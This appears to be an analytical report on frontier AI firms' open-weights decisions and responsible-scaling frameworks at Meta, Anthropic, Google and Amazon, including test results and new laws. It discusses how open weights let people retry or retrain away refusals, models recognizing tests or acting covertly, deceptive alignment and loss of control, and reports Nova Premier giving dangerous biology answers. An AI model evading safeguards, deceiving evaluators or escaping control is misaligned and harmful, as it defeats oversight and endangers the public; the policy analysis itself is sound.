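In July 2025, Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026. Meta did not release the weights, which worried developers who had built their products on Llama.

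Meta returned to open releases four months later. On August 10, the day of Zuckerberg's essay, it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Glimmer can run on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics chip and has a permissive Apache 2.0 license. Meta also promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks, according to *Zuckerberg* (Axios, 2026).

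Meta took about nine weeks to publish the promised weights. In early September, it released a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to open it. On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) presents as the company's most capable models. Meta offers both only through its own services. Three days later, it published the promised weights as Muse Spark Open. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (PyTorch, 2026) confirms that they are the weights of version 1.2.

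Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. Meta advertises in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it can run on two Apple desktop computers. This suits programmers who want privacy, but it also means that someone with bad intentions would not need to rent a data center, where the owner might notice them. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, counts it as the second open model in the Muse series, after Glimmer. Meta does not appear to have released a third by early December 2026.

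When Muse Spark Open came out, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta generally does not open its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability, according to Yicai's *Meta发布开放AI模型，但将其最强技术保持闭源* (2026). He added that Meta thought it important to keep opening good models over time. "Capability" could mean that stronger models are more dangerous, which adds little to the safety reason, or that Meta wants to keep its best technology for itself.

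The policy changes the doctrine more than Zuckerberg's essay suggests. In 2024 openness meant that people could have the model itself. In the 2026 essay he mostly promises that they can use it through free or affordable services run by Meta, and says only that Meta will open "some" models. This kind of access does spread the benefits of AI, but Meta is still a gatekeeper because it sets the terms for using Muse Wonder. Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Meta avoids this by selling access to Muse Wonder, but by the same standard so do OpenAI and Anthropic when they sell access to their models.

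### What Meta's tests found

Meta tests its frontier models for chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity risk and loss of control, which is when people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. Under its scaling framework, Meta rates a model "high risk" if its capabilities could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario on its list. Meta may then deploy the model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

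Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, rates the original Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta chose this rating because the model did well enough on tests of scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and more dangerous skills that Meta could not rule out a material contribution to an attack. With safeguards, Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". It gave cybersecurity and loss of control that same rating even without safeguards.

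Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) keeps the "high risk" rating for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards and adds that Meta could no longer rule out the same level for cybersecurity. The success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 65.4 percent to 92.9 percent. The model still did poorly on the hardest tests, succeeding in 0.5 percent of attempts on CyScenarioBench, against 26 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With safeguards, Meta again rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every domain and released the model, this time to outside developers as well.

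A rating of "high risk" before safeguards does not measure how much danger the model would add. Meta compared the original Muse Spark with three open models, which it did not name, on three tests of the obstacles facing someone trying to make a weapon. The best open model scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3 against 66.7), higher on biological threats (56.3 against 50), and the same on carrying out the operation (92). Anyone could already download a model of roughly this ability, so releasing Muse Spark openly might have given an attacker little extra help.

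This is a serious argument for openness, but it gets weaker when every developer uses it. Each developer can then cite earlier releases to argue that its own does no harm, and the least careful company sets the standard for the others. Chinese labs would have had the most influence on that standard in 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that without Muse Spark Open and the first model from the American startup Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weights models would be better than the best Western one.

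### Why a closed model can pass and an open one fail

Meta accepted the original Muse Spark for use within Meta AI, its own assistant, and the model's rating after safeguards applies to that setting. Some of the safeguards are part of Meta's service and would not come with a downloaded copy of the model. The service can detect and deter people who persist in asking for dangerous help, and it can monitor users over a long period for signs that they are planning an attack. When outside testers found ways to trick the model into breaking its rules, Meta patched most of them in Meta AI before launch, which it could do because it controlled the only copy that people were using.

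A model can still refuse dangerous requests after its weights are released, but less reliably than the published figures suggest. Muse Spark refused 98 percent of the requests in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, compared with 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4. Meta tested the deployed system, including the protections around the model, so the figure does not measure how often the model alone would refuse.

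Monitoring matters even when a model's refusals work equally well on a hosted service and on a user's own computer. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. If a service suspends an account after five attempts, the user has about a 10 percent chance of getting an answer. Someone running the model at home can try 200 times, which raises the chance to about 98 percent. Real attackers can open new accounts, so hosting protects less than this example suggests. Someone who can retrain the model at home to stop refusing doesn't need repeated attempts.

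Meta tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark 1.1, which had never learned to refuse, to find the upper limit of the model's capabilities. An attacker who removed the refusals from open weights would have something similar. Muse Spark 1.1 is very resistant to trick prompts, which succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time on one test, compared with 25.2 percent for its predecessor. That doesn't mean its refusals would survive retraining.

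Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes protections at every stage, from filtering training data to guardrails in the finished product. Filtering is the safeguard most likely to survive tampering. If Meta keeps dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never acquire the knowledge, and an attacker would have to teach the model that knowledge instead of just unlocking it. But the filtered material may also be useful to medical researchers.

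Meta says it applies the same standard to open and closed models, but that standard can lead to different verdicts on the same model depending on how it is released. For a hosted model, the relevant risk is what remains after all the safeguards, while for an open model it is closer to the risk before safeguards, minus whatever filtering and durable training have removed. A company that approves models by their residual risk therefore has to know how it will release a model before it can decide whether the model is safe enough.

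Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be open, and says the model met its framework's thresholds for release. The announcement refers readers to a model card for detailed results but does not explain how well the safeguards withstand retraining. This omission matters because Meta had rated the predecessor of Muse Spark 1.2 "high risk" without safeguards in one domain and possibly two. Unless version 1.2 was less capable in those areas, its approval rests either on safeguards that are hard for users to remove or on a judgment that similar models were already available.

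Zuckerberg's plans could also weaken the protection that hosting gives. In his essay he promises a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a user does with their agent. Meta could still run automatic checks inside the private system, but watching for patterns over weeks or months would be much harder. A closed model in this mode would share some of an open model's weaknesses.

### Safety or commerce

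Wang cited both safety and capability. Outsiders can't see how much weight Meta gave each, but they can compare what safety and commercial motives would lead it to do. If safety is the deciding factor, Meta would close a model when tests find a danger and keep it closed until it has safeguards that still work after release, even if the model is no longer worth selling. If commerce is, Meta would close any model that gives it an advantage and open it once something better has replaced it.

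Some evidence supports the safety explanation. Zuckerberg expressed his reservation about openly releasing more capable models in 2024, a year before Llama 4 failed, so he did not invent it to excuse a change of strategy. Meta also rated the first model it closed "high risk" before safeguards, and relied on hosting the model itself to reduce that risk. The extra safety training for Muse Spark Open is also consistent with concern about misuse.

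The order of the releases fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 only after it had surpassed that model twice, and three days after it launched Muse Wonder. In September it had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, although its framework requires it to test a model's dangers before deployment. It may have needed further tests for an open release, but it may also have been waiting to see how valuable the model was. When Zuckerberg announced the return to open releases, he did not attribute the pause to danger, but wrote that Meta could resume them now that its new laboratory was "up and running".

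Meta's business had changed as well. In 2024 it had no paid model service that an open release would undercut. By October 2026 it was selling developers access to its models and had reserved Muse Wonder Full for subscribers to its programming tool, Muse Code. The commercial terms of the Muse Spark Open license also let many developers, but not all, use the model for free. In his essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" because rivals copy innovations within months. A company that believes this has a good commercial reason to delay publishing its best weights, even if it has no concerns about biological weapons.

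A less convincing commercial explanation is that Meta closed its weights to stop rivals from building on its work, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 when it published versions of Llama trained on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. But Wang expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and sees this as a good thing, according to Kitson. Zuckerberg also defends distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Meta seems willing to let rivals have its second-best model but not its best.

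European law doesn't explain much either. Kitson suggests that Meta's strategy fits the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which Constantin notes include frontier releases. The exemption could make opening a small model like Glimmer a little more attractive, but it gives Meta no reason to open or close a frontier model.

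Commercial interests seem to explain which models Meta opens and when better than safety concerns do, though safety concerns have affected how Meta prepares those models. Both motives favor keeping Meta's best model closed, so the decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is weak evidence of which one matters more. If Meta kept an old model closed after it had lost its commercial value but still had dangerous abilities, that would be good evidence that safety concerns influence its decisions independently of commercial interests.

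### What the other three companies open

Google adopted this pattern before Meta did. Since February 2024 it has published the weights of its Gemma models while keeping Gemini, its main family, on its own servers. Gemma models are much smaller; the largest version of Gemma 3, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, about the size of Muse Glimmer. Despite its doctrine of containment, Microsoft has also published small models in its Phi series, including Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

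All four companies publish the weights of some models. Three clearly hold back their best, but Amazon's strongest appears to be Ergo, its new open-weights model.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon also distribute Meta's open models. Meta lists Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry among the places where customers can download Muse Spark Open. All three companies could have declined to offer a model whose safeguards users may be able to remove. But cloud companies earn money from the computing power customers use to run any company's models, so they have little commercial reason to refuse.

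A company's position in the race is a better predictor of which models it opens than its doctrine is. Meta published its best models while it was trying to catch up, and began to hold them back as it approached the frontier. Amazon, which is still catching up, now publishes what seems to be its best. A company that is behind can expect few customers to pay a premium for its model, but it can attract developers by opening it. Opening a weaker model is also easier to defend on safety grounds, because the model is less dangerous and attackers may already have something as good. That defense is more limited for Ergo, which beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in Amazon's own testing. If Amazon reaches the frontier, it will have to decide whether to keep publishing its strongest model when customers would pay for it and no open model can match it.

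## Responsible scaling at Google and Amazon

In their safety rules, Google and Amazon each promise to take certain precautions if tests show that a model has certain dangerous capabilities, and to carry on as usual if they don't. Supporters call these promises if-then commitments.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the idea of responsible scaling in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with comparable policies, including Google and Amazon.

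### From a threat to a decision

A company starts with a threat model, an account of how someone could use AI to cause severe harm and what stops them today. For example, many criminals can attack a hospital's computers with known methods, but few can find a flaw that nobody else has noticed. The company then sets its capability threshold at the skill the criminals lack. A model crosses Amazon's threshold for hacking if it would let a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks that exploit them.

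Next, the company tests the most the model can do. Testers should use a version that does not refuse requests (as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.1), give it useful tools, and let it try many times.

If the model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse, filter dangerous answers, close suspicious accounts and protect the weights from theft. It then tests the protected model to estimate the remaining risk. Finally, someone with authority decides whether to release the model widely, offer it to a few trusted users or hold it back.

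### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy matched capability levels with sets of safeguards that it called AI Safety Levels. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Keeping the promise could have put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it applied whatever competitors did.

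Anthropic made the policy more flexible in October 2024. It extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Under the revised policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would lead to further tests rather than automatically trigger stronger safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons.

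Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone.

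In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic keeps a narrower commitment to delay its models in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a company has the most reason to keep going. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

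Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Nine months later, Anthropic did delay a model on its own. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. A company can meet this threshold if it expects AI to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a ninefold annual gain in effective scale, which combines computing power and efficiency, would become an 81-fold gain. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models,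 not on what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

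The delay appears to have been voluntary. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead hard to show. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. The six-week delay evidently did not alarm investors, but they might react differently to an indefinite pause, which the original policy could have required.

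### Google's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. The latest version appears to be 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google works out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. There are five:

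| Level | What reaches it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | The model helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | The model can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
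| Research acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Research automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale for protecting model weights from the research organization RAND. Google added level 2+ to protect against disloyal employees and well-resourced non-state groups. Google accepts that states might want a model that reaches the cyber capability level, but thinks stronger security would slow innovation too much, given that defenders can also use AI and adapt. It recommends level 4 for full research automation, but says the whole field must adopt it.

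Misalignment has no Critical Capability Level of its own. Version 3.1 combines it with AI research and gives it a Tracked Capability Level, a new type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google also added one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model might otherwise cross that level between rounds of testing. When a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

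Once a model reaches a critical level, Google develops safeguards, tries to defeat them and estimates the remaining risk. It must also write a safety case, a reviewable argument that this risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the case before Google releases the model externally. For the two research levels, Google also needs approval before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. A model that could speed up AI development might be dangerous even before its release.

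Google leaves itself considerable discretion over what is acceptable. It may consider that another public model is equally capable and less well protected. It may also apply less security than it recommends if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A responsible-scaling policy can therefore permit the open release of a model that has crossed a threshold.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security but finds the section on governance thin. Google says it has allocated responsibilities across the organization but does not name the people or committee who decide. The assessment also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders.

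### Amazon's three thresholds

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in connection with the Paris AI summit in February 2025, after METR commented on it. Amazon was still applying it in January 2026. The framework sets one Critical Capability Threshold in each of three areas.

The first area is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. The second is offensive hacking, with the threshold described earlier. For both, Amazon counts only material uplift beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. If those tools include rival AI models, a model could fall back below a threshold only because its competitors had improved.

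The third area is automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it can create and release new frontier models without human researchers, and those models would be severely dangerous, for instance because they speed up work on weapons. A model that made Amazon's researchers ten times faster but still needed them would not cross it.

Amazon promises to run two kinds of test before it deploys a frontier model. A "maximal capability evaluation" measures the limits of what the model can do, and a safeguards evaluation checks whether the protections are good enough. If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the senior vice president responsible for it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and decide whether to launch. If the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has better ones.

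Among its safeguards, Amazon lists training that makes models resist harmful retraining by customers. This matters most for an open-weights model like Ergo.

### Nova Premier: a case from test to decision

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes how Amazon applied the framework to what was then its most capable model. The evaluation compared Nova Premier with an earlier model, Nova Pro, in all three areas. Two outside organizations reviewed parts of the work, Nemesys Insights on weapons and METR on AI research.

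Nova Premier scored 84 percent on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, only two points more than Nova Pro. Its practical knowledge improved more. Its score for choosing the right correction to a faulty laboratory procedure rose from 34 percent to 48 percent, and its score on a harder test with written answers rose from 10 percent to 23 percent.

Nemesys then chose 120 questions on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each answer. Nova Premier refused 17 percent of the questions and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely not answer. Amazon reports this as a failure rate of 61 percent, which implies the experts thought it should definitely not answer about 72 of the 120. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness.

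Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. This threshold concerns what a non-expert could do with the model, but the experts had graded its answers without watching non-experts use them. An accurate but incomplete answer might leave a beginner stuck, or an internet search might fill the gaps. Comparing people with and without the model would help show which, but the report on Nova Premier does not describe such a comparison.

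Nova Premier showed more cybersecurity knowledge than Nova Pro but did no better on a set of 40 hacking challenges. Amazon's security staff tried to use Nova Premier to write malware and find unknown vulnerabilities, and judged it below the threshold.

To test the model on AI research, Amazon gave it engineering tasks such as repairing a damaged language model and making a training program run faster. METR rescored the model's work on six tasks and found that every solution either did not work or was much worse than the reference solution. Amazon also ran 100 simulated scenarios in which copies of the model worked together or competed. AI judges flagged 32.2 percent of the Nova Premier agents for possibly unsafe behavior, compared with 17.4 percent of the Nova Pro agents. Amazon reviewed the flagged behavior and found nothing that crossed a threshold.

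Amazon decided that Nova Premier was safe to release with its existing safeguards. The finding on AI research is convincing, since a model that fails individual engineering tasks could hardly run a laboratory by itself. The finding on hacking is weaker because Amazon left content filters on during at least some of the tests. In one challenge, the model planned an attack, but a filter stopped it from writing the final code. METR also noticed active filters in some of the simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating certain tests without them. The framework requires Amazon to find the full extent of a model's abilities, which tests with filters on cannot show.

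The 44 dangerous answers also show a weakness in using a single threshold. Because Amazon had placed Nova Premier below it, the framework did not require better safeguards, even though the existing ones had failed on most of the questions that mattered.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study by Nemesys with nearly 800 participants. The study found that Nova 2.0 Lite gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. The model was below the overall threshold for weapons, but Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for these topics. Amazon did not publish the size of the effect, so outsiders cannot judge how close the model came to the threshold.

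Amazon also added a test of virology troubleshooting, on which expert virologists average 22.1 percent even with internet access. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 percent, and Nova Premier, which Amazon had already released, scored 30 percent. If a model can beat the average expert on this test and remain below the threshold, the decision depends heavily on how Amazon interprets the other evidence. Amazon can reasonably argue that solving laboratory problems is not the same as enabling a novice to build a weapon.

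The new model was somewhat better at hacking, solving four of the 40 challenges on its own compared with Nova Premier's one. Amazon also tested it on realistic computer networks, both alone and with a person helping, and found only a marginal improvement over human performance. METR again found that the model did not cross the threshold for AI research, this time with information from Amazon that helped rule out a severe underestimate of the model's abilities.

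### Caution that depends on tests

The best argument for responsible scaling is that it ties caution to evidence, so people can agree on it without first agreeing about how dangerous AI is. Those who think models are decades away from helping anyone build a weapon can accept the promise because they don't expect to have to keep it, while those who think the danger is close get a commitment that will soon matter. Responsible scaling also helps companies direct effort where it is needed, as when Amazon found a radiological risk and strengthened its filters for that subject. It also gives outsiders something to check, unlike Suleyman's pledge to stop developing a system that might escape human control.

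The main objection is that the tests may miss some of a model's capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concedes that models may be better at acting covertly and recognize tests more often than it believes.

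Defenders reply that a company can leave a margin for error, as Google does with its alert thresholds. But a company can choose the right margin only if it knows roughly how much its tests miss. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold buffer in computing power between its models and the next threshold, but dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not predict abilities precisely enough.

A more convincing reply is to add safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out the danger, as several companies did for biological weapons in 2025. Poor tests then lead to more caution instead of less. Amazon instead places the burden of proof on showing danger, promising safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. The stricter approach is hard to apply because almost nothing can be ruled out with certainty. By February 2026, Anthropic found that ruling out its threshold for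 AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Critics also object that companies write their own thresholds and can change them. A company with a valuable model close to a threshold has a reason to decide that the threshold was too low. Defenders answer that the early thresholds were guesses and that keeping a bad one would be foolish. They can also point out that Anthropic publishes its revisions, and that in November 2026 it declared that it had crossed a threshold, though it could have argued that its current models had not reached it.

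Both replies have some merit, but neither lets an outsider tell whether a company changed a definition to correct a mistake or to make an excuse, since the change can look the same either way. Outsiders could tell more easily if a company applied a looser threshold only to models it had not yet begun to test, because it could not then relax the rule to let a particular model through. Neither Google nor Amazon promises this in its framework.

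## The common template and how it spread

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first safety frameworks in February 2025, and by the end of that year those documents had nearly all the same parts as Google's. In 2026 Meta and Microsoft added dangers to their frameworks that Google's already covered. New laws explain much of the recent change, but the basic template predates them.

### Nine shared elements

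In December 2025, METR compared twelve companies' frameworks, checking each one for nine elements.

| Element | What the company sets out | Frameworks that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities would pose a severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | How it will prevent theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will prevent misuse of the model | 12 |
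| Halting deployment | When it will stop a release | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Full elicitation | How it will find the most a model can do | 7 |
| Timing of tests | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who checks that it follows the framework | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

Google, Meta and Microsoft had all nine elements, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42. Amazon had eight, lacking only a rule for halting development. Nvidia and the South Korean company Naver had five each, and the Canadian developer Cohere had four.

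METR drew up its list in August 2024 from three early policies, so any company that modeled its framework on those would score well. METR cautioned that some of the policies it compared differ substantially, and it checked only whether a policy included each element, not how much the policy required. For example, Amazon gets credit for promising to find the full extent of a model's abilities, although it left content filters on during some of its tests of Nova Premier.

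Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, and Meta and Google revised theirs in April. Amazon does not appear to have published a new version since its first. The revised documents still contain METR's nine elements, though Meta's framework now calls for developing a critical-risk model with mitigations instead of stopping its development.

The 2026 versions also share some newer features. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both describe how employees can report concerns without retaliation and how the company will respond to serious incidents. Meta and Google now also assess the risks of using a model inside the company.

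### Which dangers the companies cover

The companies' lists of dangers have grown more alike too, though less evenly. The 2025 column below follows METR's comparison.

| Company | Risk areas in 2025 | Risk areas in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy, including AI research | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
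| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | The same, with AI research and misalignment combined |
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Unchanged |

Google's list of risks had already grown during 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), a summary of the February version, mentions misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Google added harmful manipulation in September.

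In April 2026, Meta revised its Frontier AI Framework and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new name brings the company, which once championed openness, closer to the vocabulary of responsible scaling. Meta also added loss of control as a risk area and named two "emerging" areas that it is studying but does not yet measure against thresholds: radiological and nuclear weapons, and physical autonomy, such as a model directing a swarm of drones.

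Meta explains some of its choices about which dangers to include. It argues that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, which a model cannot supply. It also includes a danger only if the outcome is plausible and catastrophic, could not happen today without general-purpose AI, and would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that changed people's opinions over several years might fail the last test, which could be why Meta leaves it out.

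Microsoft's list of dangers is now longer than Meta's, but Microsoft has set no thresholds for its two additions, loss of control and manipulation. It writes that it is still researching how to evaluate models for them and what level of risk to accept. Until it finishes, neither danger can trigger the graded safeguards that it applies to weapons and cyberattacks.

### Promises and advice

The template's first official version was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made by sixteen companies, including all four, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to say who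 was accountable and how they would involve outsiders.

The deadline clearly had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the month of the Paris summit, and Google published its second. Microsoft traces its framework to the Seoul commitments, and Amazon says its own is consistent with them. But nobody could enforce the commitments. By METR's count, twenty companies had made them by December 2025 and only twelve had published a framework.

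The Seoul commitments let each company decide which dangers to cover, so they better explain why the frameworks have similar parts than why all four companies worry about biological weapons and hacking.

The companies could discuss such questions in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four belong. Amazon cites a Forum brief when defining an uplift study, and Microsoft says it draws on the Forum's report on risk categories and thresholds. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes forums like this one as a chance "to adopt recommendations from other leading companies".

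METR has advised AI companies as well as assessed them. It commented on Amazon's framework before publication and has worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. In *Published company policies*, METR offers to help any frontier developer considering a framework. It has also written an example that anyone may copy, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice and secondarily on elements it had found in companies' existing policies.

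### What the new rules require

Since July 2025, three sets of public rules have described what a framework should contain.

| Rules | Status | What a framework must cover | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way of complying with the binding AI Act | Measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached; safeguards; how the company decides that a risk is acceptable; who is responsible | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
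| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, weight security, incidents and internal use | Expert help with the same weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Largely the same topics as California | Largely the same dangers as California |

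The EU's rules apply to the most capable models on the European market. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of its Code of Practice, gives developers of these models a detailed way to comply, but they may choose another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

California's law applies its framework requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's law has the same revenue threshold and will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

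SB 53 requires companies to address its ten topics but does not specify how well they must perform on any of them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the bill passed, notes that the bill sets no particular standards. A company with a weak method of testing for biological risk could comply by describing that method accurately. The law is therefore likely to make frameworks similar in structure without making them equally strict.

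SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million. This makes existing promises more credible, since a company that breaks them now risks a fine as well as bad publicity. The penalties could also discourage ambitious promises, because each added commitment is another one the company could be fined for breaking.

### Did legal duty make the frameworks alike?

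Microsoft provides the most direct evidence that law has shaped the frameworks. Its change log describes the February 2026 version as an update "following finalization of" the EU Code, the RAISE Act and SB 53. The changes it lists include the addition of loss of control and harmful manipulation, two dangers named in the Code.

In the log, Microsoft expressly attributes only two changes to regulation, namely which models the framework covers and how often the company updates it. It gives no separate reason for adding the two dangers, but it presents the whole revision as a response to the new rules and now screens every model that falls under the European, California or New York requirements for frontier models.

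Microsoft might have added loss of control anyway, because its new contract with OpenAI let it pursue AGI alone, which made the danger more relevant to its work. But Mustafa Suleyman had been warning about uncontrollable AI since 2023, and he had run Microsoft AI for almost a year when the company left loss of control out of its first framework. His beliefs were evidently not enough to get it included. The contract also does not explain why Microsoft added harmful manipulation.

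Parts of Meta's framework closely resemble SB 53, though its change log mentions no law. Meta now counts a model as frontier AI if its training used at least 10^26 operations, close to California's threshold. Its employees can report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase also used in SB 53. Meta's example of physical autonomy describes a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", words that appear in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Meta also plans to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use, as California requires.

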